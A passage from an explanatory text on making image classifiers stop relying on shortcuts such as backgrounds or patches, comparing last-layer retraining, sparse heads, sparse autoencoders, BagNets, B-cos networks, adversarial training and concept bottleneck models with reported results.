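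The example also assumes that the two concepts add up. A feature equal to max(b, ℓ) would be 1 for any bird among leaves, whatever its beak, and no weight could recover the information about the beak. Addition is a fair approximation on at least one standard dataset, where *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that the logits for a bird on a background were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone.

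### Retraining only the head

The 2,048 weights are too many to choose by hand, but a computer can learn them from images in which the shortcut doesn't work. If the head in the beak example were trained on equal numbers of all four kinds of photograph, the widest-margin rule would be proportional to $z_1 - z_2$.

Kirichenko and colleagues do this with real networks, using a method they call Deep Feature Reweighting. They train a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, discard its head and keep the feature extractor fixed. Then they train a new head on a small set of held-out images with the same number from each group, where a group is a combination of class and shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. They add a penalty on the absolute size of the head's weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero, and average the heads trained on ten random balanced subsets.

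They compared it with Group DRO, which trains the whole network and needs to know the group of every training image.

| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA hair colour, worst group | CelebA hair colour, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original head | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Retrained head | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

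Retraining about 2,000 weights per class thus did roughly as well as retraining everything. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets, but that average counts each group in proportion to its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues also checked that the network had already learned the bird features. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. On mismatched images, its accuracy in the worst group was only 38.4%. When they put the same birds on plain grey, its accuracy for the worse of the two classes was 94%, nearly the same as for a network trained on grey backgrounds (95.5%). The network had therefore learned good features for recognising birds, but the background features outweighed them in the last layer.

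Retraining only the head has a limited effect, however. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the extractor of an ordinary ImageNet network and retrained its head on the stylised images that Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues had made to weaken texture. Shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Shape bias is a doubtful measure of how much a network relies on shape, but the gap is large. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% when only the head was retrained, and to 60.3% when the whole network was trained on the stylised images.

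The trainer supplies knowledge by labelling each held-out image, for instance as "land" or "water", and nobody has to draw a box or interpret a feature. But someone has to know what the shortcut is and find enough images that contradict it. Delzer and Bender's results suggest that finding too few is a serious problem, since this method did worse than most explanation-based ones in their tests with little data and very strong shortcuts.

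### What a new head leaves behind

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the experiment and then examined the features the new head kept. On Waterbirds they got similar results, with worst-group accuracy rising from 72.9% to 92.6%. They also used the skin lesion images from Rieger and colleagues, where only benign lesions have coloured patches, and pasted patches onto some malignant lesions to fill the missing group.

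| Test images | Original head | Retrained head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy improved on malignant lesions without patches, the worst group at the start, but ignoring patches can't explain most of the improvement, because a pasted patch hardly affected the original head's accuracy on malignant lesions (64.4% against 65.0%). A simpler explanation is that the new head predicts "malignant" more readily because the balanced set had equal numbers of benign and malignant images, while the training set had about seven and a half benign images for each malignant one. That would also explain why the new head makes more mistakes on benign lesions.

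The patches also affect the retrained head. When the image contains a patch, its accuracy is 18 points higher on benign lesions and 13 points higher on malignant ones. Perhaps the head learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, since that difference reveals the label in this dataset.

Le and colleagues sorted the final features by where in the image they were active. Some responded to patches, skin or the edge of the image, and the new head gave these zero weight. Others responded to the lesion even when a patch was present. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. The new head kept some of this third kind, so Le and colleagues conclude that it may still classify images for the wrong reasons.

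A mixed feature with a large weight doesn't prove this, since both features in the beak example are mixed but the leaves cancel. One has to look at the whole weighted sum, which Le and colleagues did for several images with patches. In some of them, the map for the retrained head still covered part of the patch. They acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate and that one medical dataset isn't enough for a general conclusion. Features that switch from one object to another also behave more like max(b, ℓ) than like a sum, which makes cancelling difficult.

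The small size of the balanced set may be part of the problem. It had at most 240 lesion images, 60 from each group, to fit 2,048 weights, and on average 96% of the new head's weights ended up at zero. A penalty that favours few and small weights also discourages cancelling. In the beak example, the penalty is 4 for the weights (2, −2), but only 1 for relying on $z_1$ alone with a weight of 1.

### Masks that redirect a prediction

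Deleting features can still give strong control over the label. In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022) worked with a VGG16 that sorts small images into 16 ImageNet classes. They used the 8,192 numbers from its last convolutional stage, which pass through several more layers before the network chooses a class.

To find out which of these features matter for which class, they trained a decision tree to predict the class from them. At each branching point, the tree computes a weighted sum of a few features and sends the image right if the sum is positive and left if it is negative. The tree had 39 nodes and used 1,366 of the features. Its test error was 7.9%, close to the network's 6.8%.

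ReLU features are never negative, and the constants in this tree were practically zero. If a mask sets every feature with a positive weight at some node to zero, only negative terms remain and every image goes left. By repeating this along the path to one class, Hada and colleagues could send all images to that class. They then applied the masks to VGG16 itself, without the tree. Almost all test images received the chosen label, for each of the 16 classes, and the masks depended on only about 200 features. Preventing the network from choosing a particular class also generally worked, but less consistently.

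As a control, they mixed all the features with a rotation, which loses no information, and trained a new tree. When they forced the tree to use few features, its test error rose to 11.3%. The original features, unlike arbitrary mixtures of them, evidently work in small groups associated with classes.

However, controlling which label the network gives is a weaker form of control than controlling why it gives that label. As Hada and colleagues note, one could also replace every image's features with a fixed list that the network classifies as "Siberian husky". This would work just as reliably, whatever the pictures showed. A trainer who wants the network to recognize a goldfish by the fish and not by the bowl has to know which features respond to which. A smaller tree grouped the classes largely by surroundings, with bald eagles near container ships and coral reefs. Hada and colleagues say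 it remains an open problem which concepts such groups of features encode.

### Heads that use fewer features

Wong and colleagues make the features easier to inspect by giving each class fewer of them. Their new head for an ImageNet ResNet-50 minimises the errors on the labels plus a penalty on its weights β, known as the elastic net:

$$\lambda\Big(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j \beta_j^2 + \alpha\sum_j |\beta_j|\Big)$$

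A larger λ leaves fewer features in use. An accurate head needs only about 20 features per class instead of 2,048. The head that Wong and colleagues chose had an accuracy of 72.24%, compared with 74.03% for the ordinary head.

They also tested how much each head depends on its ten features with the largest weights per class.

| Head | All features | Ten largest only | Everything except the ten largest |
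|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| Sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |

Deleting the ten most important features for each class from the ordinary head leaves a classifier that is still right more than half the time, because much of the information is repeated in other features, as leaves are in the beak example. The same deletion from the sparse head removes nearly all the information, so the sparse head's largest weights are a far better guide to what it uses.

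This makes individual mistakes easier to trace. Wong and colleagues found that they could correct over 30% of the sparse head's errors by setting a single feature to zero. Annotators who didn't know the labels said the pattern behind this feature was present in about 71% of the misclassified images, compared with 17% for a random feature. In one case, the pattern was red tips on a pair of maracas. But the researchers choose the feature after seeing the mistake, and another image may need a different one. Permanently deleting the red-tip feature from the head could cause it to misclassify photographs in which red tips are good evidence.

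Using fewer features also doesn't make them purer. Among the features that the sparse head used for "quill", one seemed to detect a feather-like texture and another a glass bottle in the background. The sparse head lets a trainer see the bottle feature and set its weight to zero, as long as that feature doesn't also respond to feathers.

### Finding the features to suppress

Choosing features by eye is slow, and sorting images into groups takes work too. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, use the network's own mistakes instead. For each class y and each final feature i, they compare images of that class that the network gets wrong with images that it gets right:

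$$\delta_i^y = \text{median of } |z_i| \text{ when wrong} - \text{median of } |z_i| \text{ when right}$$

If a feature is strong in misclassified waterbirds and weak in correctly classified ones, it may be responding to land. Zheng and colleagues zero out every feature that has a positive score for any class, then retrain the head on an equal number of images from each class. They repeat both steps and choose among the resulting heads without using group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

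| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Head retrained, no features suppressed | 82.7% | 53.9% |
| Features chosen using training images | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| Features chosen using held-out images | 92.2% | 83.1% |
| Held-out images used for choosing and for retraining | 92.5% | 87.3% |

Balancing the classes accounts for about half the improvement on Waterbirds but only a small part on CelebA, where suppressing features matters much more. The method needs held-out images because a network makes few mistakes on images it has memorised. On Waterbirds, the held-out images show each kind of bird equally often on land and on water. So although the method uses no group labels, it still depends on someone having collected images that expose the shortcut.

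Suppression also has to be complete. On CelebA, setting the chosen features to zero raised worst-group accuracy from 73.0% to 87.3%, but multiplying them by 0.2 lowered it to 71.5%. The head can undo a partial reduction by making the weight five times as large, since $0.2z \times 5w = wz$. Setting the features to zero also lowered average accuracy from 93.9% to 90.3%.

The beak example shows how this method could fail. Among thin-beaked birds, the trained head correctly classifies the one in front of the sky, with features (0, 0), and misclassifies the one among leaves, with features (1, 1). Both features therefore score 1, so the method would suppress both and leave none. Zheng and colleagues accept that a suppressed feature may also contain useful information. Their results suggest that a ResNet-50 has enough other features to make up for most of the loss.

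In their theoretical analysis of a simplified linear model, the retrained classifier still gives the shortcut the same weight as before and improves because it gives more weight to the intended cue.

### Splitting mixed features with a sparse autoencoder

Instead of working around entangled features, one can try to replace them with cleaner ones. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small additional network that rewrites the features z as a longer list of numbers c, its codes, most of which are zero for any one image. It then rebuilds the features from the codes:

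$$c = \text{ReLU}(Ez + e), \qquad \hat z = Dc + d$$

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants e and d to minimise the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the codes:

$$\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j c_j$$

Each column of D is a direction in feature space, usually with its length fixed at 1 so that the network can't shrink the penalty just by rescaling. No one labels any concepts, but researchers hope that the description with the fewest active codes will have one code for beaks and another for leaves.

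Ignoring the lengths, the ideal codes in the beak example are

$$c_{\text{beak}} = 2z_1 - 2z_2 = b, \qquad c_{\text{leaf}} = -z_1 + 2z_2 = \ell$$

If a trainer sets the leaf code to zero and rebuilds the features, they are (1, 0.5) for a thick beak and (0, 0) for a thin one, with or without leaves. So the trainer could switch off the leaves this way, but not by deleting an original feature.

But the sparsest description can merge concepts that a trainer wants to keep separate. In the biased training photographs, thick beaks and leaves always occur together. Describing a thick-beaked bird with separate directions of length 1 requires codes of 1.12 and 1.41, a total penalty of 2.53. A single "beak among leaves" direction needs one code of 2.5. The slightly lower penalty encourages merging, and switching off the merged code removes the beak along with the leaves. Training the autoencoder on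 more varied photographs should help, for the same reason that a balanced set helps the head.

Editing is also difficult when the autoencoder reconstructs the features imperfectly. If the editor passes only the rebuilt features to the head, the classifier loses whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Adding the missing part back also restores any trace of the leaves in that part.

*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a method called M-CBM, which extracts codes from a trained classifier with a sparse autoencoder and has a multimodal language model name them. The names help a person choose what to edit, but a plausible name doesn't show that switching off the code removes the classifier's reliance on the concept. Showing that would require testing on images where the shortcut fails and comparing the result with switching off random codes. Vitry and colleagues' method passed a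 test of this kind on Waterbirds, but it used a related decomposition instead of a sparse autoencoder.

*S²COPE* uses named concepts to change the training data instead of the features. A vision-language model proposes descriptions of images, and training rewards descriptions that fit their own image better than other images. On the skin lesions, the resulting concepts found 83.4% of the coloured patches, and 95.5% of the images they flagged had a patch. When Xiang and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained a linear classifier, the rate of errors caused by patches on malignant lesions fell from 74.9% to 59.9%. The reduction is useful, but most of these errors remained even though the concept had a clear name and the method found it reliably.

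### When the feature was never learned

All of these methods require the features to encode the beak in some form. If the extractor learned only about leaves, so that $z_1 = \ell$ and $z_2 = 0.5\,\ell$, every weighted sum of the two is a multiple of $\ell$. Then a balanced set can't help the head use the beak, and a sparse autoencoder can't separate it out.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested for this failure with two-part images. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which is very easy to learn. The bottom half showed the intended cue, which was a harder digit (7 or 9), a coat or dress, or a car or truck. They trained a ResNet-20 from scratch on each version, with the top half matching the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. Then they trained a new linear classifier on the network's features, using balanced images, to see whether it could recover the cue in the bottom half.

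At 95% and 99%, the new classifier recovered the intended cue almost as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. At 100%, the original networks relied entirely on the top half and got every image in the worst group wrong. The new classifier still recovered the digits and the clothes with high accuracy, but not the cars and trucks. So a network can learn features that it doesn't need for the training labels, but it is more likely to miss them when the shortcut is perfect and the intended cue is much harder to learn.

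The Waterbirds results may be better than a trainer can usually expect, because those networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of birds. Training from scratch on images where thick beaks appear only among leaves puts less pressure on a network to represent beaks at all.

Before editing a head, a trainer can run the same test by collecting balanced images and checking whether a linear classifier can predict the intended cue from the final features. If it can't, the information may exist in a non-linear form or in an earlier layer, or the balanced set may be too small. If those explanations are ruled out, the extractor has to learn the cue from training photographs in which thick beaks and leaves appear separately.

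## Do other network designs make guidance through pixels easier?

Better training photographs can help an extractor learn about beaks, but the path from pixels to features is still deep and non-linear, and the features still have no names. Some researchers have changed the network's design instead. Each design changes only some of these properties, so comparing the designs gives a rough indication of which properties make guidance hard.

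### Evidence added up patch by patch

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, shrank the receptive fields. Their BagNets are ResNet-50s in which most of the 3 × 3 filters become 1 × 1 filters, so that each position in the last feature map depends on a patch of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. The same linear head scores every patch $x_p$, and the network averages the scores over all P patches:

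$$s_k = b_k + \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} w_k\cdot\varphi(x_p)$$

The main difference from an ordinary ResNet-50 is how much of the photograph each position depends on.

A trainer who distrusts a timestamp can leave every patch that touches it out of the sum. The other patches contribute exactly what they did before, and the trainer doesn't have to choose a colour to cover the timestamp. If edits are further apart than the width of a patch, their joint effect on a logit is the sum of their separate effects. But the patches overlap, and those that touch a timestamp 20 pixels wide cover an area 84 pixels wide, so leaving them out also removes some evidence about the surroundings.

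Features within a patch are still as hard to control through pixels. The four-pixel network becomes a tiny BagNet if we average $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead of taking the larger. Blacking out pixel 2 can still create a bar, and since both patches contain pixel 2, we can remove it without this side effect only by dropping both patches. Similarly, a patch on a grosbeak's beak gives one score for "grosbeak" that doesn't separate the beak's size from its colour. If the head lies outside the patch, the network can't compare the beak with the head.

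BagNets make some shortcuts easy to spot. They often recognised a tench by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera. But someone would have to find the finger patches in each photograph to make the network ignore fingers everywhere.

BagNets using 33-pixel patches had the right class among their top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet from 2012. Brendel and Bethge present this as giving up a bit of accuracy for interpretability. BagNets are also slower than a ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570.

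They then masked image patches one at a time and all together to test how far ordinary networks behave in the same additive way. In VGG-16, parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart interacted little. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions, so adding up the effects of separate edits predicts their combined effect less well in those networks.

### Weights that line up with the image

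B-cos networks keep the wide receptive fields and change the weighted sum itself. The ordinary sum w · x equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, fix the length of w at 1 and raise the cosine to a power B:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \lVert x\rVert\;|\cos(x,w)|^{B}\;\text{sign}(\cos(x,w))$$

With B = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. With B = 2, a unit whose weights are at 60 degrees to its input gives a quarter of the largest possible output, whereas an ordinary sum would give half. Only well-aligned weights produce large outputs, and training rewards large outputs for the correct class. The weights therefore come to resemble patterns that matter for the label.

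For any one image, the whole network reduces to

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x$$

with no image-dependent constant left over, so the contributions of the input numbers add up exactly to the output. When Böhle and colleagues draw the row of W(x) for a class as a picture, it looks much like the object. They also tested the networks on grids of nine photographs from different classes, and nearly all the positive contributions to a class's score came from the right photograph.

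An exact sum for one image doesn't predict the output after someone changes the image, because the effective weights still depend on the image. Take a single unit with B = 2, weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (3, 4). The input lines up perfectly with the weights, so the output is 5, of which 1.8 comes from the first number and 3.2 from the second. If we set the first number to zero, the cosine between the input and the weights falls to 0.8, and the output is 4 × 0.8² = 2.56 instead of 3.2.

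The price in accuracy is small, as Böhle and colleagues' ImageNet results show:

| Design | Ordinary version | B-cos version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 77.3% | 75.4% |

Longer training brought the B-cos DenseNet up to 74.4% as well. The B-cos networks took up to 60% more computing time than ordinary ones of the same size. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extends the design to transformers, and Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, convert existing trained networks. The converted networks often classify better than B-cos networks trained from scratch, with a fraction of the training.

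A trainer who guides one of these networks with a box gets a map that accurately accounts for the output. The networks that Rao and colleagues guided with a few boxes were of this kind. An accurate map addresses the objection that a penalty may act on a misleading one, but a network can still keep the penalty low by using a copy of the cue inside the box.

### Networks trained against small changes

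Adversarial training leaves the layers alone and changes the objective. Before each update, a search finds the small change δ to each training image that increases the loss most, and the network then trains on the altered image:

$$\min_\theta\;\text{average over images of}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta)$$

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained ResNet-50s this way and repeated the kind of search that had given a car the features of a dog. With an ordinary network, the result again usually looked like the starting photograph, but with the adversarially trained one it looked like the photograph whose features the search was matching, even without an image prior. When they allowed only small changes to the pixels, the search could no longer match the features.

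They could even raise one feature at a time. Raising a given feature kept producing the same recognisable pattern, whether they started from different photographs or from noise. They added stripes to some photographs and red limbs to others this way, stopping once the chosen feature was larger than all the rest.

That is much closer to setting a chosen feature through the pixels than anything an ordinary network allows. But people chose the names "stripes" and "red limbs" after looking at the results, and the search didn't hold the other features fixed. A trainer who wants to change beak size has no guarantee that any feature represents it.

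Why should resistance to tiny changes make gradients look like objects? Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, start from the fact that photographs fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values, which they treat as a *manifold*, a curved surface. At any photograph, the input gradient splits into a part along the surface, which leads towards other plausible photographs, and a part pointing off it, which leads towards static. The two parts are at right angles, so

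$$\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 = \lVert\nabla_{\text{on}} f\rVert^2 + \lVert\nabla_{\text{off}} f\rVert^2$$

A penalty on the whole gradient shrinks both parts. Shrinking the first makes the classes harder to tell apart, but shrinking the second does not make the classifier worse on real photographs.

The two equal pixels from the discussion of gradient penalties are a small example of this. The weights (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (5, −2) give the same score to every image in which the two pixels are equal, but their squares add up to 9, 4.5 and 29. A penalty on the gradient's size therefore favours (1.5, 1.5), which points in the direction in which the images vary.

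Srinivas and colleagues found roughly this pattern in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. As they strengthened the training, the networks first became less sensitive to changes off the surface, and the gradients grew more like the directions a diffusion model would use to make an image more natural. Past a certain point, the networks also lost sensitivity along the surface, and accuracy fell steeply. They say they have no rigorous proof that robust training causes this, and they had to estimate the surface with another network. Engstrom and colleagues mention that adversarial training slightly reduces accuracy and is challenging on the full ImageNet.

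The bigger problem for guidance is that a network whose gradients look like the object can still rely on a shortcut. In Srinivas and colleagues' account, the gradients of an ideal classifier ignore only the parts of the image that are independent of the label, so they don't ignore a background that predicts the class. Adversarial training also gives a network little reason to ignore the red and green squares on the bird photographs, because turning a red square green is a large change. It may even make a box less useful, because if the weights are spread evenly over two copies of a cue, a box that covers one copy leaves out half the evidence.

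### Features with names

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives one layer a single unit for each human concept and trains each unit to predict its concept. The head receives only these predictions, which makes each one something like the asthma column. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur on an X-ray is an artefact can change the bone spur prediction, and the head recomputes the diagnosis.

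There are three ways to train such a model. The *independent* version trains the head on the true concept values, the *sequential* version trains it on the predictions of a finished concept predictor, and the *joint* version trains both parts together. Koh and colleagues used 112 bird attributes from CUB-200, such as wing colour and beak shape. They also made a harder dataset, TravelingBirds, by pasting each species onto its own type of background and shuffling the pairing for the test. The table gives each model's error rate in classifying species.

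| Model | CUB-200 | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2 to 7 percentage points. It raised accuracy when the backgrounds were shuffled, probably because many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute isn't associated with any single background. But the models still misclassified nearly half of the birds on shuffled backgrounds.

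Koh and colleagues tested corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the annotated ones. On knee X-rays, where the model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, correcting two of them reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, they had to correct several groups of attributes to get a large gain, partly because they picked the groups at random. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers assumed that the expert never makes a mistake and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

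Corrections also work only if the head uses the concepts as intended. They worked best in the independent version, whose head was trained on the true concept values. In a joint model that gave the concepts too little weight during training, substituting the correct values made the grades slightly worse.

Koh and colleagues also tried to find the concepts in an ordinary network after training. Their linear classifiers got 9.3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. Even if the classifiers had been accurate, they still wouldn't have known how to change one concept in the network without changing the others.

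The bottleneck moves the difficulty with pixels to an earlier stage without removing it. An ordinary convolutional network still predicts the concepts, so a "heavy beak" unit may partly respond to wing bars. The list of concepts may also be too short. CUB-200's attributes, for example, don't separate the bunting from the grosbeak, so a head that receives only yes-or-no values for them can't tell the two species apart.

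### What else a concept score contains

In practice, a bottleneck model might separate them anyway, because its scores are usually numbers between yes and no, which can hold information beyond the concept itself. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed all the fours and fives from the images. The true answer to both questions was then always no, so the head should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

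The extra information comes from how confidently the model rules out a concept. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it tends to get a higher score for "is a 4", and the head can learn from such differences. This is called *leakage*. It occurred even though Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concept predictor first, without reference to the odd-or-even task.

Joint training can make leakage much stronger. In an artificial task that depended on three independent concepts, only two were provided for training. A network that used the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875, but the jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 by passing information about the third concept through the scores for the other two. Rounding the scores to yes or no reduces leakage but may not end it, since even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a good deal of information about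 the images.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as what the scores ĉ reveal about the label y beyond the yes-or-no concepts c:

$$I(y;\hat c\,|\,c) = H(y\,|\,c) - H(y\,|\,\hat c, c)$$

where H measures the remaining uncertainty. If this is above zero, a score of 0.3 for "heavy beak" is no longer just a 30% chance of a heavy beak, as *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out. Someone who overwrites it with 1 then also deletes whatever else it carried. Designs that give each concept a list of numbers may leak even more, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

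Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues for keeping leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage must therefore be inaccurate. He proposes training models to give the right label when a person has set all the concepts, so that the leaked information remains but doesn't interfere with corrections. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalises surplus information in the scores. Its models' accuracy rises steadily with each group of concepts that a user corrects, while models with strict yes-or-no concepts start much lower and improve slowly at first.

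The example of the bunting and the grosbeak suggests that Espinosa Zarlenga is right about accuracy. But the leaked information isn't tied to any named concept, so the more a model depends on it, the less a person can control by editing the concepts.

### Masks that the network learns itself

*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) puts the masking inside the network and uses no human hint. At several depths, a small extra network assigns a 1 or a 0 to each position in the feature map. Positions marked 0 are removed, and the classifier uses what remains from all these depths. The masks are trained only with the loss on the labels and, on the harder datasets, a penalty that gradually reduces the share of positions kept to a target such as 25%.

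They added this to ConvNeXt-tiny, a fairly recent convolutional network, and got the following results. "Map on object" is the share of a Grad-CAM-type attribution map that falls on the object, and the Waterbirds accuracies are for the worst group.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Map on object |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 95% matching backgrounds | 81.6% → 92.7% | 68.3% → 75.0% |
| Waterbirds, 100% matching backgrounds | 39.6% → 74.0% | 57.2% → 58.0% |
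| TravelingBirds | 59.5% → 77.4% | 74.4% → 85.0% |
| ImageNet100 (100 ImageNet classes) | 89.2% → 90.1% | 91.4% → 92.8% |

These are large gains for a method that needs no boxes, and it doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. But it adds layers, and the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which helps them recognise birds. The choice of network also matters a lot. Plain ConvNeXt-tiny already scored 59.5% on TravelingBirds, compared with about 52% for Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models.

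The accuracy gains are more certain than the explanation for them. Alshami and colleagues suppose that a network limited to a few positions will use the ones that generalise best. But on the fully matched Waterbirds, accuracy rose by 34 points while the map hardly changed. In one setting that kept 35% of the positions, accuracy on the 95% version rose to 90.7% while the map's share on the bird fell to 63.0%. So the masks probably don't work simply by directing the network to the bird.

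Alshami and colleagues describe the result as "what you see causes what you get". That is true of positions in the feature map, since a position marked 0 contributes nothing at that depth. It's less true of the photograph, because a position over the bird may also contain information about the water behind it. The trainer also can't choose which positions the network keeps, so nothing in the method corrects a network that keeps the wing bars and drops the beak.

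### Which property matters most?

Depth by itself doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. BagNets have about as many layers as a ResNet-50, yet the effect of dropping a patch from the sum is still known exactly. A B-cos DenseNet has 121 layers, and its output for each image is still an exact sum of contributions from the image's pixels.

Non-linearity matters more, because it makes a pixel's weight depend on the rest of the picture. None of these designs removes it, and a design that did would be a linear classifier, which is far less accurate. B-cos and adversarially trained networks make the changing weights easier to recognise, which helps people see what the network responds to, but they don't give a pixel a fixed meaning.

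Wide receptive fields cause most of the difficulty in making a network ignore a timestamp, and BagNets largely solve this by using small ones. But small receptive fields don't help make the network use the size of the beak, and may make that harder.

For that second kind of aim, I expect the lack of named features to matter most. The best evidence is concept bottleneck models, which keep the deep, non-linear extractor with its wide receptive fields but still let a person correct a concept by changing one number. This evidence is indirect because the experiments used different tasks and networks. Because of leakage, the number may also encode information beyond the concept it is named for. Someone also has to name the concepts and label the training images with them.
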